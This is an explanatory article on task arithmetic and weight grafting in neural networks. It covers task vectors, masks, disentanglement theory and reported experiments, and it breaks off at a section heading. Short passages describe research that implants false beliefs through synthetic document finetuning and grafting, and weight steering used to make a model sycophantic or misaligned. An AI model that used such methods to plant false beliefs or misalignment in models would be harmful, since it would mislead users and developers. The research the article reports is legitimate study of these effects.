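# Transferring learned knowledge between neural networks by adding and swapping weights

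## Models, weights and the difference that finetuning makes

Task arithmetic and model grafting transfer what one neural network has learned to another by working directly with their weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns an input into an output. Finetuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, changes these numbers. Researchers can subtract the original weights from the finetuned ones to find how much each weight changed. They then add these differences to another network's weights, subtract them, or copy some of them, and the receiving network often gains or loses the corresponding ability without further training.

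Most of the definitions come from two papers. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named the difference between finetuned and original weights a task vector and tested it on image classifiers and language models. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) copied small selections of finetuned weights into the original network. Later work applied the same operations to facts and beliefs instead of skills. For example, in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained false beliefs into one version of a model and added the resulting weight change to another version.

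### Inside a language model

Most of this research concerns language models that use the transformer architecture, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model computes these probabilities. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, revises that vector layer by layer, and then converts the vector at the last position into the probabilities.

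The vector that accompanies each token through the layers is the residual stream. It works as a running total: each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. A layer contains two blocks, attention and feedforward (also called an MLP), and in the standard design they act one after the other:

h′ = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h′ + Feedforward(h′)

The attention block moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes how much to draw from every earlier position, takes a weighted mixture of their contributions, and adds the result to the stream. It uses four weight matrices: the query and key matrices set the proportions of the mixture, the value matrix determines what each position contributes, and the output matrix turns the mixture into an addition to the stream. The feedforward block handles each position separately. It multiplies the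 vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) associate attention mainly with routing information, and feedforward blocks often with retrieving facts.

Every block adds to the same stream, so the final vector is a sum with one term for each block. But each block computes its term from the total that earlier blocks leave, so changing an early block also changes what later blocks add. This makes it hard to credit each block with its own share of an answer.

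The vectors in the stream are activations, which differ for every text. The weights are the entries of the matrices, and once training has ended they stay the same from text to text. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights. For the operations below, the whole model can be treated as one long list of numbers, θ.

### Training in stages

Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of general text. Developers often follow it with midtraining, a shorter stage of the same kind on selected data. Post-training then turns the network into a usable assistant. It usually begins with supervised finetuning on example conversations and continues with training on preferences between answers or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Below, "base model" means the pretrained network before the finetuning under discussion, "finetuned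 model" means the same network after it, and "post-trained model" means a base model that has been through instruction tuning and, often, reinforcement learning.

Many models can be trained from the same base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose base model was trained in successive stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of base models with their post-trained versions, lists three lines of post-training that start from the 7B Olmo 3 base: "Think" for explicit reasoning, "Instruct" for conversation, and "RL-Zero", which applies reinforcement learning without supervised finetuning first.

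Finetuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and compute, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation instead. This method, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the pretrained weights and trains two thin matrices beside each large one. If the original matrix W is k × d, the adapter consists of a k × r matrix B and an r × d matrix A, where r (the rank) is small. The layer then computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

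*BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the adapter contributes nothing before training, and that the product BA can be merged into W afterwards. In weight arithmetic, an adapter is therefore a weight difference that needs no subtraction. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) forms its task vectors by multiplying B by A and applying the adapter's fixed scaling factor. Although the change is low-rank, BA generally has a nonzero entry in every cell of the large matrix, and the small number of trainable parameters does not show whether the change is confined to one place.

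### The task vector and the mask

Ilharco and colleagues define the task vector as the finetuned weights minus the base weights, entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

To apply it, one adds a multiple of it to some model's weights:

θ_new = θ_host + λτ

The number λ is the scaling coefficient (some papers write α). Ilharco and colleagues chose it by testing candidate values on held-out data. A negative λ subtracts the task vector. The model that supplies the weights or the difference is the donor, and the one that receives them is the host.

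The second operation copies finetuned values for some weights and leaves the others alone. It needs a mask γ, a list as long as the model itself, with a one for every weight to copy and a zero for every weight to keep:

θ_new = θ_base + γ∘(θ_ft − θ_base)

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Panigrahi and colleagues call this operation grafting, and they find the mask by optimization. Nutter and colleagues use the same word for adding a whole weight difference to a post-trained model. Here, grafting means putting weights, or a weight difference, learned in one model into another without further training.

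A model with four weights is enough to show both operations. Suppose that it takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y = w₃ · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + w₄

This is a feedforward block with a single hidden unit. Its nonlinear step, max(0, ·), replaces any negative number with zero. In this example, finetuning changes the weights from (1, −1, 2, 0.5) to (1, 0.5, 3, 0.5), so the task vector is (0, 1.5, 1, 0). A second model, with the same base but trained on something else, has the weights (2, −1, 1, 0.5) and serves as a host. The table gives each model's output when both inputs are 1.

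| Model | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, −1, 2, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Finetuned | (1, 0.5, 3, 0.5) | 5.0 |
| Base + τ (λ = 1) | (1, 0.5, 3, 0.5) | 5.0 |
| Base + ½τ | (1, −0.25, 2.5, 0.5) | 2.375 |
| Base, mask (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 3, 0.5) | 5.0 |
| Base, mask (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 2, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| Base, mask (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 3, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Host | (2, −1, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 |
| Host + τ | (2, 0.5, 2, 0.5) | 5.5 |

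Adding the task vector to its own base with λ = 1 returns the finetuned model, and so does using a mask of all ones. Both results follow from the definitions and would hold however complicated the change in weights was, so they are not discoveries about networks.

The partial masks are more informative because they separate the effects of the two weights. Finetuning raised the output by 4.5. Copying only w₂ raises it by 3, while copying only w₃ has no effect, because the hidden unit in the base model is zero for this input and w₃ is multiplied by zero. The remaining 1.5 appears only when both weights change together. The effects of weight differences on the output therefore don't necessarily add, even though the differences themselves add exactly. For the same reason, half the task vector gives less than half the effect, and the full task vector raises the host's output by 4, compared with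 4.5 for the base model.

The host also shows how adding differs from copying. Addition moves its third weight from 1 to 2, which keeps the host's own training as an offset. Copying would set that weight to 3, the finetuned value, and erase what the host had learned there. Applying a full mask to this host would turn it into the finetuned model.

Entry-by-entry arithmetic requires two lists of weights with the same length and layout, so Ilharco and colleagues allow a task vector to be added to any model of the same architecture. The result is not necessarily useful, however. As Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, the hidden units of a layer can trade places without changing the function the network computes, provided that their incoming and outgoing weights move with them. A simple feedforward network with L hidden layers of n units each has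 (n!)^L such equivalent arrangements. Two networks that began from different random weights will generally end up with unrelated arrangements, so the thousandth weight of one has no particular connection with the thousandth weight of the other. Models finetuned from a common ancestor start with its arrangement and mostly keep it.

Besides the weight difference τ, "task vector" can also mean a pattern of activations that a model computes from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) introduced this second meaning.

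### Three senses of "counterfactual"

Papers on weight transfer often describe their results as counterfactual, and they mean at least three things by it.

Swapping weights can show what a network would have output had only a certain component been finetuned. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, run a pretrained model with chosen weight matrices replaced by those from its finetuned version, and they can change which matrices are replaced from token to token. A researcher who suspects that the late feedforward blocks supply a newly learned fact can predict what the model will answer with only those blocks swapped in, then test the prediction. In the four-weight model, someone who expected w₃ alone to account for the change would predict a higher output than the 0.5 that the swap produces. A "finetuned" component here has the values from the full finetuning run,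 which usually differ from those it would have if it were trained by itself with everything else frozen.

That alternative run belongs under a different sense of the word, the model that a changed training history would have produced. The direct test is to run both histories, which *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) does on a small scale with twin pretraining runs. The twins are bit-for-bit identical for 199 steps. At step 200, one row of one batch receives a different text (a 194-token passage in the main comparison), so any later divergence between the twins comes from that row.

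Running a large model's training twice is rarely affordable, and weight arithmetic offers an estimate. Suppose that a developer wants to know how a post-trained model would have turned out had certain documents been part of its midtraining. Nutter and colleagues finetune the base model on the documents and add the resulting difference, Δ, to the existing post-trained model. By rearrangement

θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

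which is the base model plus the effect of the documents plus the old post-training update. The equation is exact, but as a prediction it rests on an assumption. Real post-training would have started from θ_base + Δ, not from θ_base, and might have moved the weights in another direction. To check, they also trained a 14-billion-weight model the long way, with the documents in midtraining and post-training after it.

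In the remaining sense, a counterfactual statement is just a false one that a model learns to assert. One of Nief and colleagues' datasets, for example, pairs real actors with real films they were never in. Researchers most often teach such claims through synthetic document finetuning, in which they generate many documents (news articles, reports, internal memos) that portray the claim as true and train the model on them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) notes that this takes a separate finetuning run for every fact, and looks for a way to use only one. False claims are convenient in experiments because the model cannot already have learned them in pretraining. They are training content rather than predictions, although an experiment may use one to test a prediction. Nutter and colleagues do this when they install a false belief in a base model, graft it onto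 the post-trained model, and ask whether the belief and the rest of the model's behaviour remain intact after the transfer.

Adding a task vector to a network can transfer a skill even if the skill is spread across every weight, because the addition changes all the weights at once. A successful transfer therefore does not show that the knowledge is modular, meaning held in a part that one can locate, remove or move without changing the rest. Modularity is a stronger claim and has its own criteria.

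## Adding and subtracting whole weight differences

The simplest way to use a task vector is to apply all of it, with one scaling coefficient for the whole network. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted vectors to make a model worse at a task, added vectors to combine tasks, and built vectors by analogy for tasks with little or no labelled data. Most of their experiments used CLIP, a family of image classifiers pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each candidate class. New classes therefore need new descriptions but no new weights, so every finetuned model keeps the weight layout of its base.

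### Subtraction

The task vectors came from eight tasks: recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and scenes, and classifying two sets of satellite photographs. For each task, Ilharco and colleagues finetuned CLIP for 2,000 steps, computed the task vector and subtracted a multiple of it from the base model. They then measured the resulting model's accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, a general object-recognition benchmark used as a control.

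To choose the multiple λ, they tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest that preserved at least 95% of the base model's ImageNet accuracy. This rule guarantees a good score on ImageNet, the control task, so the informative result is how far accuracy on the target task falls. The table gives the results for ViT-L/14, the largest of the three CLIP models they tested.

| ViT-L/14 | Average accuracy on target tasks | ImageNet accuracy |
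|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Finetuned on the target task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Base minus task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Base with a random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Finetuned by gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The random vector had the same size as the task vector in every layer. It reduced ImageNet accuracy just as much but lowered the target average by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. The drop in the target average therefore depends on the direction in which the weights move, not only on the distance.

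Gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its error on the target task, made the model forget the tasks almost completely but also ruined its performance on ImageNet. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tuned the strength of the subtraction but used gradient ascent at full strength. Intermediate points between the base model and the gradient-ascent model gave a better trade-off than subtraction.

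Results on single tasks suggest that subtraction can leave part of an ability intact. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, below the score of about 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits. For accuracy to be that low, the model's answers must still depend on the digit shown, so the subtraction seems to have pushed the model away from the right answers while leaving at least some of its ability to tell digits apart.

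Scene recognition was harder to remove, with accuracy falling only from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that the scenes overlapped with the ImageNet pictures, but excluding related ImageNet classes made little difference. They found that subtraction lowers accuracy most on tasks where finetuning had raised it most. If a model already does something well, finetuning has little to add, and the resulting vector gives no clear direction to reverse. This weakens the method when the aim is to remove a strong existing behavior, and it also matters for attempts to remove facts by subtraction.

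For text, the researchers finetuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with high toxicity ratings. The finetuned model produced toxic text in 57% of samples, compared with 4.8% for the base model. Subtracting the task vector from the base model reduced this to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the next token badly, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. The researchers chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the base model's. A random vector changed neither measure. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic text but raised perplexity above ten billion. Ordinary finetuning on non-toxic comments did worse than subtraction on both measures, with 1.8% toxic samples and a perplexity of 17.2.

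"Negation" can mean subtracting the task vector from the base model, but *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) uses it to mean subtracting the vector from the finetuned model, which gives back the base. The paper proves that the result has a higher error than the finetuned model if the network is wide enough. This proof does not cover subtracting the vector from the base model.

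### Addition and analogy

Ilharco and colleagues added two or more task vectors to one base model. They report normalised accuracy, which is the combined model's accuracy on a task divided by that of a model finetuned on that task alone. Pairs of task vectors averaged 98.9%. With all eight, the best model reached 91.2%, so a single network came fairly close to eight specialists, but interference lowered its accuracy somewhat. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, repeated the eight-task experiment and got 88.8% with ViT-L/14 but only 76.5% with the smaller ViT-B/32. The method needs no training on the combined tasks, but it needs examples from them to choose λ.

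Vectors can also come from public models. Ilharco and colleagues finetuned T5, a language model from Google, on four text-classification tasks. For each task, they tried adding vectors from 427 compatible models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and kept the best one. This raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6, a small gain for such a wide search.

An analogy uses three known vectors to estimate a fourth. Suppose that someone has labelled product reviews from Amazon, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp, and wants a model that judges whether a Yelp review is positive. The estimate is

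τ(Yelp, sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon, sentiment) + [τ(Yelp, text) − τ(Amazon, text)]

The two text vectors come from language-model training on the unlabelled reviews. Their difference should keep what distinguishes Yelp from Amazon and cancel the rest. The researchers used separate scaling coefficients for the sentiment vector and for the text vectors.

With the middle-sized T5, the analogy scored 93.0% on Yelp, compared with 92.3% for training on Amazon sentiment alone and 93.4% for training on labelled Yelp reviews. The gain was larger in the reverse direction, where accuracy on Amazon rose from 90.8% to 92.7%. The largest T5 gained almost nothing on Yelp, where it already scored 95.0%. In a similar experiment with CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues combined photographs and sketches of different object classes to estimate a vector for a missing combination. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points on average, about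 as much as a hundred labelled examples would have given.

For two image tasks, vectors taken after a few hundred steps of finetuning worked about as well as those taken at the end. High learning rates damaged the combined models more than the individual ones.

### Contrastive differences

A task vector contains everything that finetuning changed, including things nobody wanted. The vector from toxic comments, for example, probably reflects the style and subjects of online comments as well as their toxicity. One way to remove the unwanted part is to finetune the same base model twice, on data that differ only in the behaviour of interest, and subtract one result from the other:

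w = τ₊ − τ₋ = (θ₊ − θ_base) − (θ₋ − θ_base) = θ₊ − θ₋

If both runs change the weights by a shared amount s, and the behaviour adds b in one run and −b in the other, then w = (s + b) − (s − b) = 2b. The shared change cancels exactly only if both runs make it in the same weights and by the same amounts. If the two runs learn the same style through different weight changes, some of that style will remain in w.

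Fierro and Roger call this contrastive weight steering in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). They used it to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and, in other tests, to make a model misaligned. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. Weight steering often generalised better to situations unlike the training data, and it could change behaviour further before the model's general abilities declined.

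Finetuning on a particular task sometimes made models more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests. Weight steering partly reversed these side effects while keeping the improvement on the task. Fierro and Roger also found preliminary evidence that high similarity between a finetuning update and an "evil" weight direction is a sign of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model harmful much more broadly.

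### Weight disentanglement

Because the effects of weight changes on the output need not add, there is no general reason for two task vectors to combine well. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues asked what must be true of a network for addition to succeed. Let D₁, …, D_T be the sets of inputs that belong to T tasks, with no input in more than one set. Let θ₀ be the base weights, τₜ the task vector for task t, and αₜ its scaling coefficient. Ideal task arithmetic would satisfy

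f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x is in Dₜ

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x is in none of the sets

When the combined model sees a digit, it behaves as if only the digit vector were there, and on unrelated images it behaves like the base model. The authors show that this is equivalent to a property they call weight disentanglement, in which the output splits into a sum,

f(x; θ₀ + Σₜ αₜτₜ) = g₀(x) + Σₜ gₜ(x; αₜτₜ)

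where each gₜ depends only on its own task vector and is zero outside Dₜ, and g₀ is zero on all the task inputs.

To measure how close a real model comes, they add two task vectors to the base model and count how often, on each task's inputs, its predictions differ from those of a model with only that task's vector. The error is the sum of the two rates. For CLIP, the error was low near the base weights and rose once the scaling coefficients went above 1, which fits the observation that the best coefficients are usually below 1. The error can be low even when the predictions are wrong, because if a task vector makes a model bad at its own task, the combined model can reproduce that bad performance perfectly.

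The definition also requires each task to have its own set of inputs. Digits and satellite photographs meet this condition, but sycophancy and toxicity can appear in response to almost any prompt. A weight change that steers these behaviours should therefore affect most inputs, so its success needs another explanation.

### The tangent-space model

Earlier researchers had proposed a simple reason for the success of addition. Finetuning moves the weights only a little, and over a small enough distance any smooth function is close to a straight line. One can then replace the network by its linear approximation around the base weights:

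f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ) = f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives the rate at which the output for image x changes with each weight. The approximation is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of the image. Because the approximation always uses the gradient at the base weights, the effects of two task vectors on its output add exactly.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether this explanation holds for CLIP. They applied ordinary task vectors to the linear approximation instead of the network. If finetuning had stayed in the linear range, performance would have been about the same. They also finetuned the linear approximation itself, so that training could adapt to its limits. The table shows accuracy after adding all eight vectors, with normalised accuracy in brackets, and accuracy on the target task after subtraction, where lower is better.

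| Method | Addition, ViT-B/32 | Addition, ViT-L/14 | Subtraction, ViT-B/32 | Subtraction, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 71.4% (76.5%) | 85.1% (88.8%) | 24.0% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary vectors in the linear model | 57.1% (81.9%) | 75.2% (90.0%) | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| Linearised finetuning | 76.5% (85.4%) | 88.5% (93.5%) | 10.9% | 7.9% |

Moving the ordinary vectors into the linear model lowered accuracy after addition by 14.3 points for ViT-B/32 and 9.9 for ViT-L/14. The ordinary network was therefore using nonlinear effects, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. Normalised accuracy still rose, because the linear model started out worse at each task but lost less when the tasks were combined.

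Linearised finetuning kept most of this advantage and recovered much of the lost single-task accuracy. Compared with ordinary finetuning across the three CLIP models, it raised accuracy after addition by up to 5.8 points and lowered target accuracy after subtraction by up to 13.1 points more. The benefit for addition was smaller in the largest model than in the other two. The method also takes more computation, because both training and using the model require calculations with the gradient.

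Linearity is also unnecessary in principle. A function that outputs a²x for positive x and b²x for negative x is not linear in its weights, since doubling a quadruples the output on positive inputs. But a affects the output only for positive inputs, and b only for negative ones. The weight changes for a task that uses only positive numbers therefore don't interfere with those for a task that uses only negative numbers.

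In the linear model, one can say more precisely when tasks stay apart. Training on task t changes the output at a new input x by a weighted sum of terms

k(xᵢ, x) = ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

with one term for every training example xᵢ. The function k, known as the neural tangent kernel, is large when two inputs depend on the weights in similar ways. If the contributions from satellite photographs cancel or vanish on pictures of cars, learning the satellite task leaves the cars alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues broke the kernel into its component functions and found that those representing a satellite task were indeed stronger on satellite images than on car images.

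This separation appears to come from pretraining. When the researchers repeated the addition experiment from shared, randomly initialised weights, ViT-B/32 averaged 48.5% on individual tasks, but adding the vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3%. For the vectors to combine, the shared starting point had to be a network that had already learned useful features.

### Why orthogonal updates can interfere

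Ilharco and colleagues noticed that task vectors from different tasks are usually close to orthogonal, meaning that their dot product is near zero relative to their lengths. Similar tasks, such as two kinds of digit recognition, had somewhat larger overlaps. They suggested that near-orthogonality might let vectors combine with little interference. A function with two weights shows that orthogonality is not sufficient:

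f(x) = a · b · x

With a = b = 1, the output has slope 1. One update raises a to 2, and another raises b to 2. Their weight differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a dot product of zero.

| Weights (a, b) | Actual slope | Slope in the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 3 |

Each update adds 1 to the slope, but together they add 3. Writing the changes as p and q explains the difference:

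(1 + p)(1 + q) = 1 + p + q + pq

The product pq appears only when both updates are applied. It accounts for a third of the total change when both updates are 1, but adds only 0.01 to a change of 0.2 when both are 0.1. This is one reason small scaling coefficients can reduce interference. Real networks have many such products, because each layer multiplies the output of earlier layers by its own weights.

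The linear model drops the product pq, but this still does not ensure disentanglement. Suppose that one task uses positive values of x and the other uses negative values. Raising b for the negative inputs also changes the output on the positive ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give the condition that matters in the linear model: the task vector of task j must be orthogonal to the gradient on the inputs of task t,

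τⱼ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every x in Dₜ

In the example, the gradient is (x, x). Its dot product with (0, 1) is x, which is not zero, even though the two task vectors are orthogonal.

Near-orthogonality is also common in networks of this size for reasons unrelated to the tasks. Two random directions in N dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√N, which is 0.0001 for a hundred million weights. The same caution applies to reports that skill and knowledge updates are nearly orthogonal. A low cosine shows that two updates point in different directions in weight space, but whether they interfere depends on how the network uses them.

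### Straight lines between finetuned models

Another way to study addition is to look at the models that lie between two finetuned models in weight space. For weights θᵢ and θⱼ, these are the models with weights αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ, where α runs from 0 to 1. Two models trained on the same task have linear mode connectivity if the loss, the error that training reduces, stays about the same along the whole line:

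L(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ) ≈ L(θᵢ) ≈ L(θⱼ)

The function a · b · x again gives a small counterexample. The weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) both solve a task that requires a slope of 2, but their midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), gives a slope of 2.25, so it doesn't.

Linear mode connectivity compares models on a single task, so it can't directly explain why models for different tasks combine. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, looked at the activations inside the models instead. They found that, at each layer ℓ, models finetuned from the same base approximately satisfy

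f^(ℓ)(αθᵢ + (1 − α)θⱼ) ≈ αf^(ℓ)(θᵢ) + (1 − α)f^(ℓ)(θⱼ)

where f^(ℓ) is the activation vector that the layer produces. They call this cross-task linearity. Averaging the weights of two finetuned models gives roughly the average of their activations, even when the models learned different tasks.

Adding task vectors is a case of averaging. The weights θ₀ + λ(τᵢ + τⱼ) lie halfway between θ₀ + 2λτᵢ and θ₀ + 2λτⱼ, which each add one vector at double strength. If cross-task linearity holds, the combined model's activations are the average of those two models' activations. In the two-weight function, the two models are (3, 1) and (1, 3), which both have slope 3. Their midpoint, (2, 2), has slope 4, so cross-task linearity fails there.

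Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that the approximation held well in finetuned image and text models. To test whether averaged activations can support two tasks, they averaged the block 9 activations of two edited CLIP models and passed the result through the remaining layers of the base model. The averaged activations performed comparably on both tasks, while activations from a single edited model supported only one. Subtracting a task vector from the weights had nearly the same effect as subtracting the corresponding change in activations.

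The authors prove that cross-task linearity leads to an additive formula resembling weight disentanglement. The proof assumes that the property is transitive, meaning that if models A and B have it, and B and C have it, then so do A and C. They observed this in their experiments but did not prove it. The formula writes the combined output as a sum with one term for each vector, but unlike the original definition of weight disentanglement, it does not require a term to be zero on other tasks' inputs. More pretraining strengthened cross-task linearity in their tests, as did greater similarity between the pretraining and finetuning tasks. Similarity between the two finetuning tasks made little difference.

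### Task vectors as accumulated gradients

Finetuning changes weights by following the gradient of the loss, so a task vector is a record of those steps. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025), in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*, use this to relate addition to multitask training, in which a model learns all the tasks together. Suppose that finetuning on task t takes one step with learning rate η, using the whole dataset. The task vector is then

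τₜ = −η∇Lₜ(θ₀)

Adding the vectors with scaling coefficient λ gives

θ₀ + λΣₜ τₜ = θ₀ − λη Σₜ ∇Lₜ(θ₀)

This is exactly one step of multitask training with learning rate λη. After more steps, the two procedures give different results, because each finetuning run computes its gradients at its own weights, whereas multitask training computes them all at shared weights. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues prove that the difference is proportional to η² when the learning rate is small, and that it depends on how quickly the gradients change as the weights change.

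The exact result applies when an epoch is a single step on all the data. Ilharco and colleagues took 2,000 steps on batches of 128 images and used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the gradients, so the theorem doesn't cover their task vectors. The numerical bound on the error also requires a feedforward network with bounded weights, inputs and activation-function derivatives.

The experiments suggest that this account is still useful outside those conditions. In tests on vision tasks, gradients from the first five epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the first epoch's gradient. Combining models trained for one epoch worked about as well as combining fully trained ones, which agrees with the earlier finding that a few hundred steps were enough. *Model Merging* (2026) restates the gradient result and adds that the changes within each layer are close to low-rank, which can help compress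 task vectors and reduce interference.

If adding weight differences resembles multitask training, it should have the same problems. When two tasks require opposite changes to the weights, their gradients conflict, and adding their weight differences cannot satisfy both. The gradient theory explains what addition approximates but does not identify which tasks are compatible.

### When related tasks help or hurt

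In *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove conditions for compatibility in a nonlinear transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is to decide between two labels. Each task has a pattern that favours one label and an opposite pattern that favours the other, and whichever appears more often in the input determines the answer. The dot product of two tasks' patterns, written here as ρ, is positive for aligned tasks, zero for irrelevant ones and negative for contradictory ones.

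Li and colleagues add the first task vector at full strength and the second with coefficient λ. They prove that the combined model does well on both tasks if ρ is zero or positive and

λ ≥ 1 − ρ + β

where β is a small quantity that depends on the training conditions. More closely aligned tasks need less of the second vector because the first already contributes to both. The coefficient can't be made arbitrarily large, since the error on the first task may grow with it. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ gives good performance on both.

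A model can forget the second task without losing the first if the tasks are unrelated and λ is zero or negative, or if they are contradictory and λ is negative within certain limits. If the tasks are closely aligned, removing one also damages the other. These guarantees require enough training data and steps, a wide enough network, and tasks defined by simple patterns.

The researchers checked the predictions on coloured handwritten digits, which the model classified as odd or even. In the second task, the relation between colour and the correct answer could be similar to that in the first, absent or reversed. The table shows accuracy on both tasks at the best value of λ for each purpose.

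| Relation between tasks | Learning both | Forgetting the second |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8% and 88.4% (λ = 1.4) | 95.0% and 50.3% (λ = −0.6) |
| Aligned | 95.6% and 92.5% (λ = 0.2) | 95.2% and 90.5% (λ = 0) |
| Contradictory | 79.5% and 62.5% (λ = 0.6) | 94.2% and 5.0% (λ = −1) |

For aligned tasks, the best attempt at forgetting still left the model with 90.5% accuracy on the task it was supposed to forget. For contradictory tasks, the final model got 95% of the second task's answers wrong. The task has only two possible answers, so reversing each of the model's answers would make it 95% accurate, which means it still had the relevant information.

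Li and colleagues also prove that combining several vectors with suitable coefficients can solve a new task if its pattern overlaps with that of at least one old task. In a test with two source tasks, the best combination was 1.2 times one vector minus 0.6 times the other. It scored 91.7% on a third task, compared with 88.1% and 45.1% for the individual models and 92.2% for finetuning directly on that task. Subtraction can therefore help a model learn a new task if the old task relied on a misleading pattern.

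The spillover between aligned tasks also appeared in a language model. The researchers trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, to reproduce two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. A score for overlap with the original text fell by 37% for that book, 35% for the second Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. This order fits the theory, though performance got worse even on the less related task of reproducing Austen's novel.

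### Beyond CLIP

CLIP is an open-vocabulary model, so users can define new classes by writing text descriptions. A closed-vocabulary classifier has a fixed list of categories built into its output layer and usually needs a new layer for a different list. The new layer has no counterpart in the base model, so subtraction cannot produce a task vector for it. Ilharco and colleagues left such cases for later work and suggested combining only the weights that the models share.

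The experiments with coloured digits used a vision transformer pretrained on a fixed set of ImageNet categories. Some of the evidence for cross-task linearity came from ResNet-18, a different kind of image network, pretrained on five classes of small pictures and finetuned on other sets of five. These effects therefore don't require pretraining on captions. But the closed-vocabulary tests are much narrower than the eight-task CLIP experiments. The coloured-digit tasks shared the same two labels, and the ResNet-18 tests compared activations instead of measuring a combined classifier's performance.

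### Training models to combine well

Weight disentanglement describes when adding and subtracting weight differences succeeds, but does not explain how this arises. Liu and colleagues propose that different tasks rely on different internal features, which they represent by columns of the weight matrices. They prove that tasks are disentangled if their sets of features do not overlap and the linear approximation holds. They acknowledge that this condition is an ideal, since real tasks often share features.

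Their practical method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty to the finetuning loss. If ΔW is the change in a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix, the penalty for that layer is

‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

The penalty is smallest when the columns of the change are orthogonal and have length one. It applies within one task and does not require data from other tasks. Liu and colleagues argue that it also tends to make the vectors of different tasks orthogonal, and they observed this in CLIP. Their proof that this leads to disentanglement uses the linear approximation and assumes that the gradient on a task's inputs points roughly along that task's vector. The function a · b · x meets neither condition, because it has the product term pq and its gradient lies at 45 degrees to both updates.

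On the eight-task CLIP benchmark, OrthoReg raised the combined ViT-L/14's accuracy from 84.1% to 88.2% and its normalised accuracy from 89.2% to 100.1%. The authors interpret the 100.1% as evidence of almost no interference, but normalised accuracy also rises when the individual models get worse. Dividing each accuracy by its normalised value implies that the individual models averaged about 94% with ordinary finetuning and 88% with OrthoReg. For ViT-B/32, the same estimate falls from about 91% to 78%, while the combined model improves by only three points. OrthoReg produces better combined models, but part of the apparent reduction in interference comes from comparing them with weaker individual models.

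## Copying selected weights from one model into another

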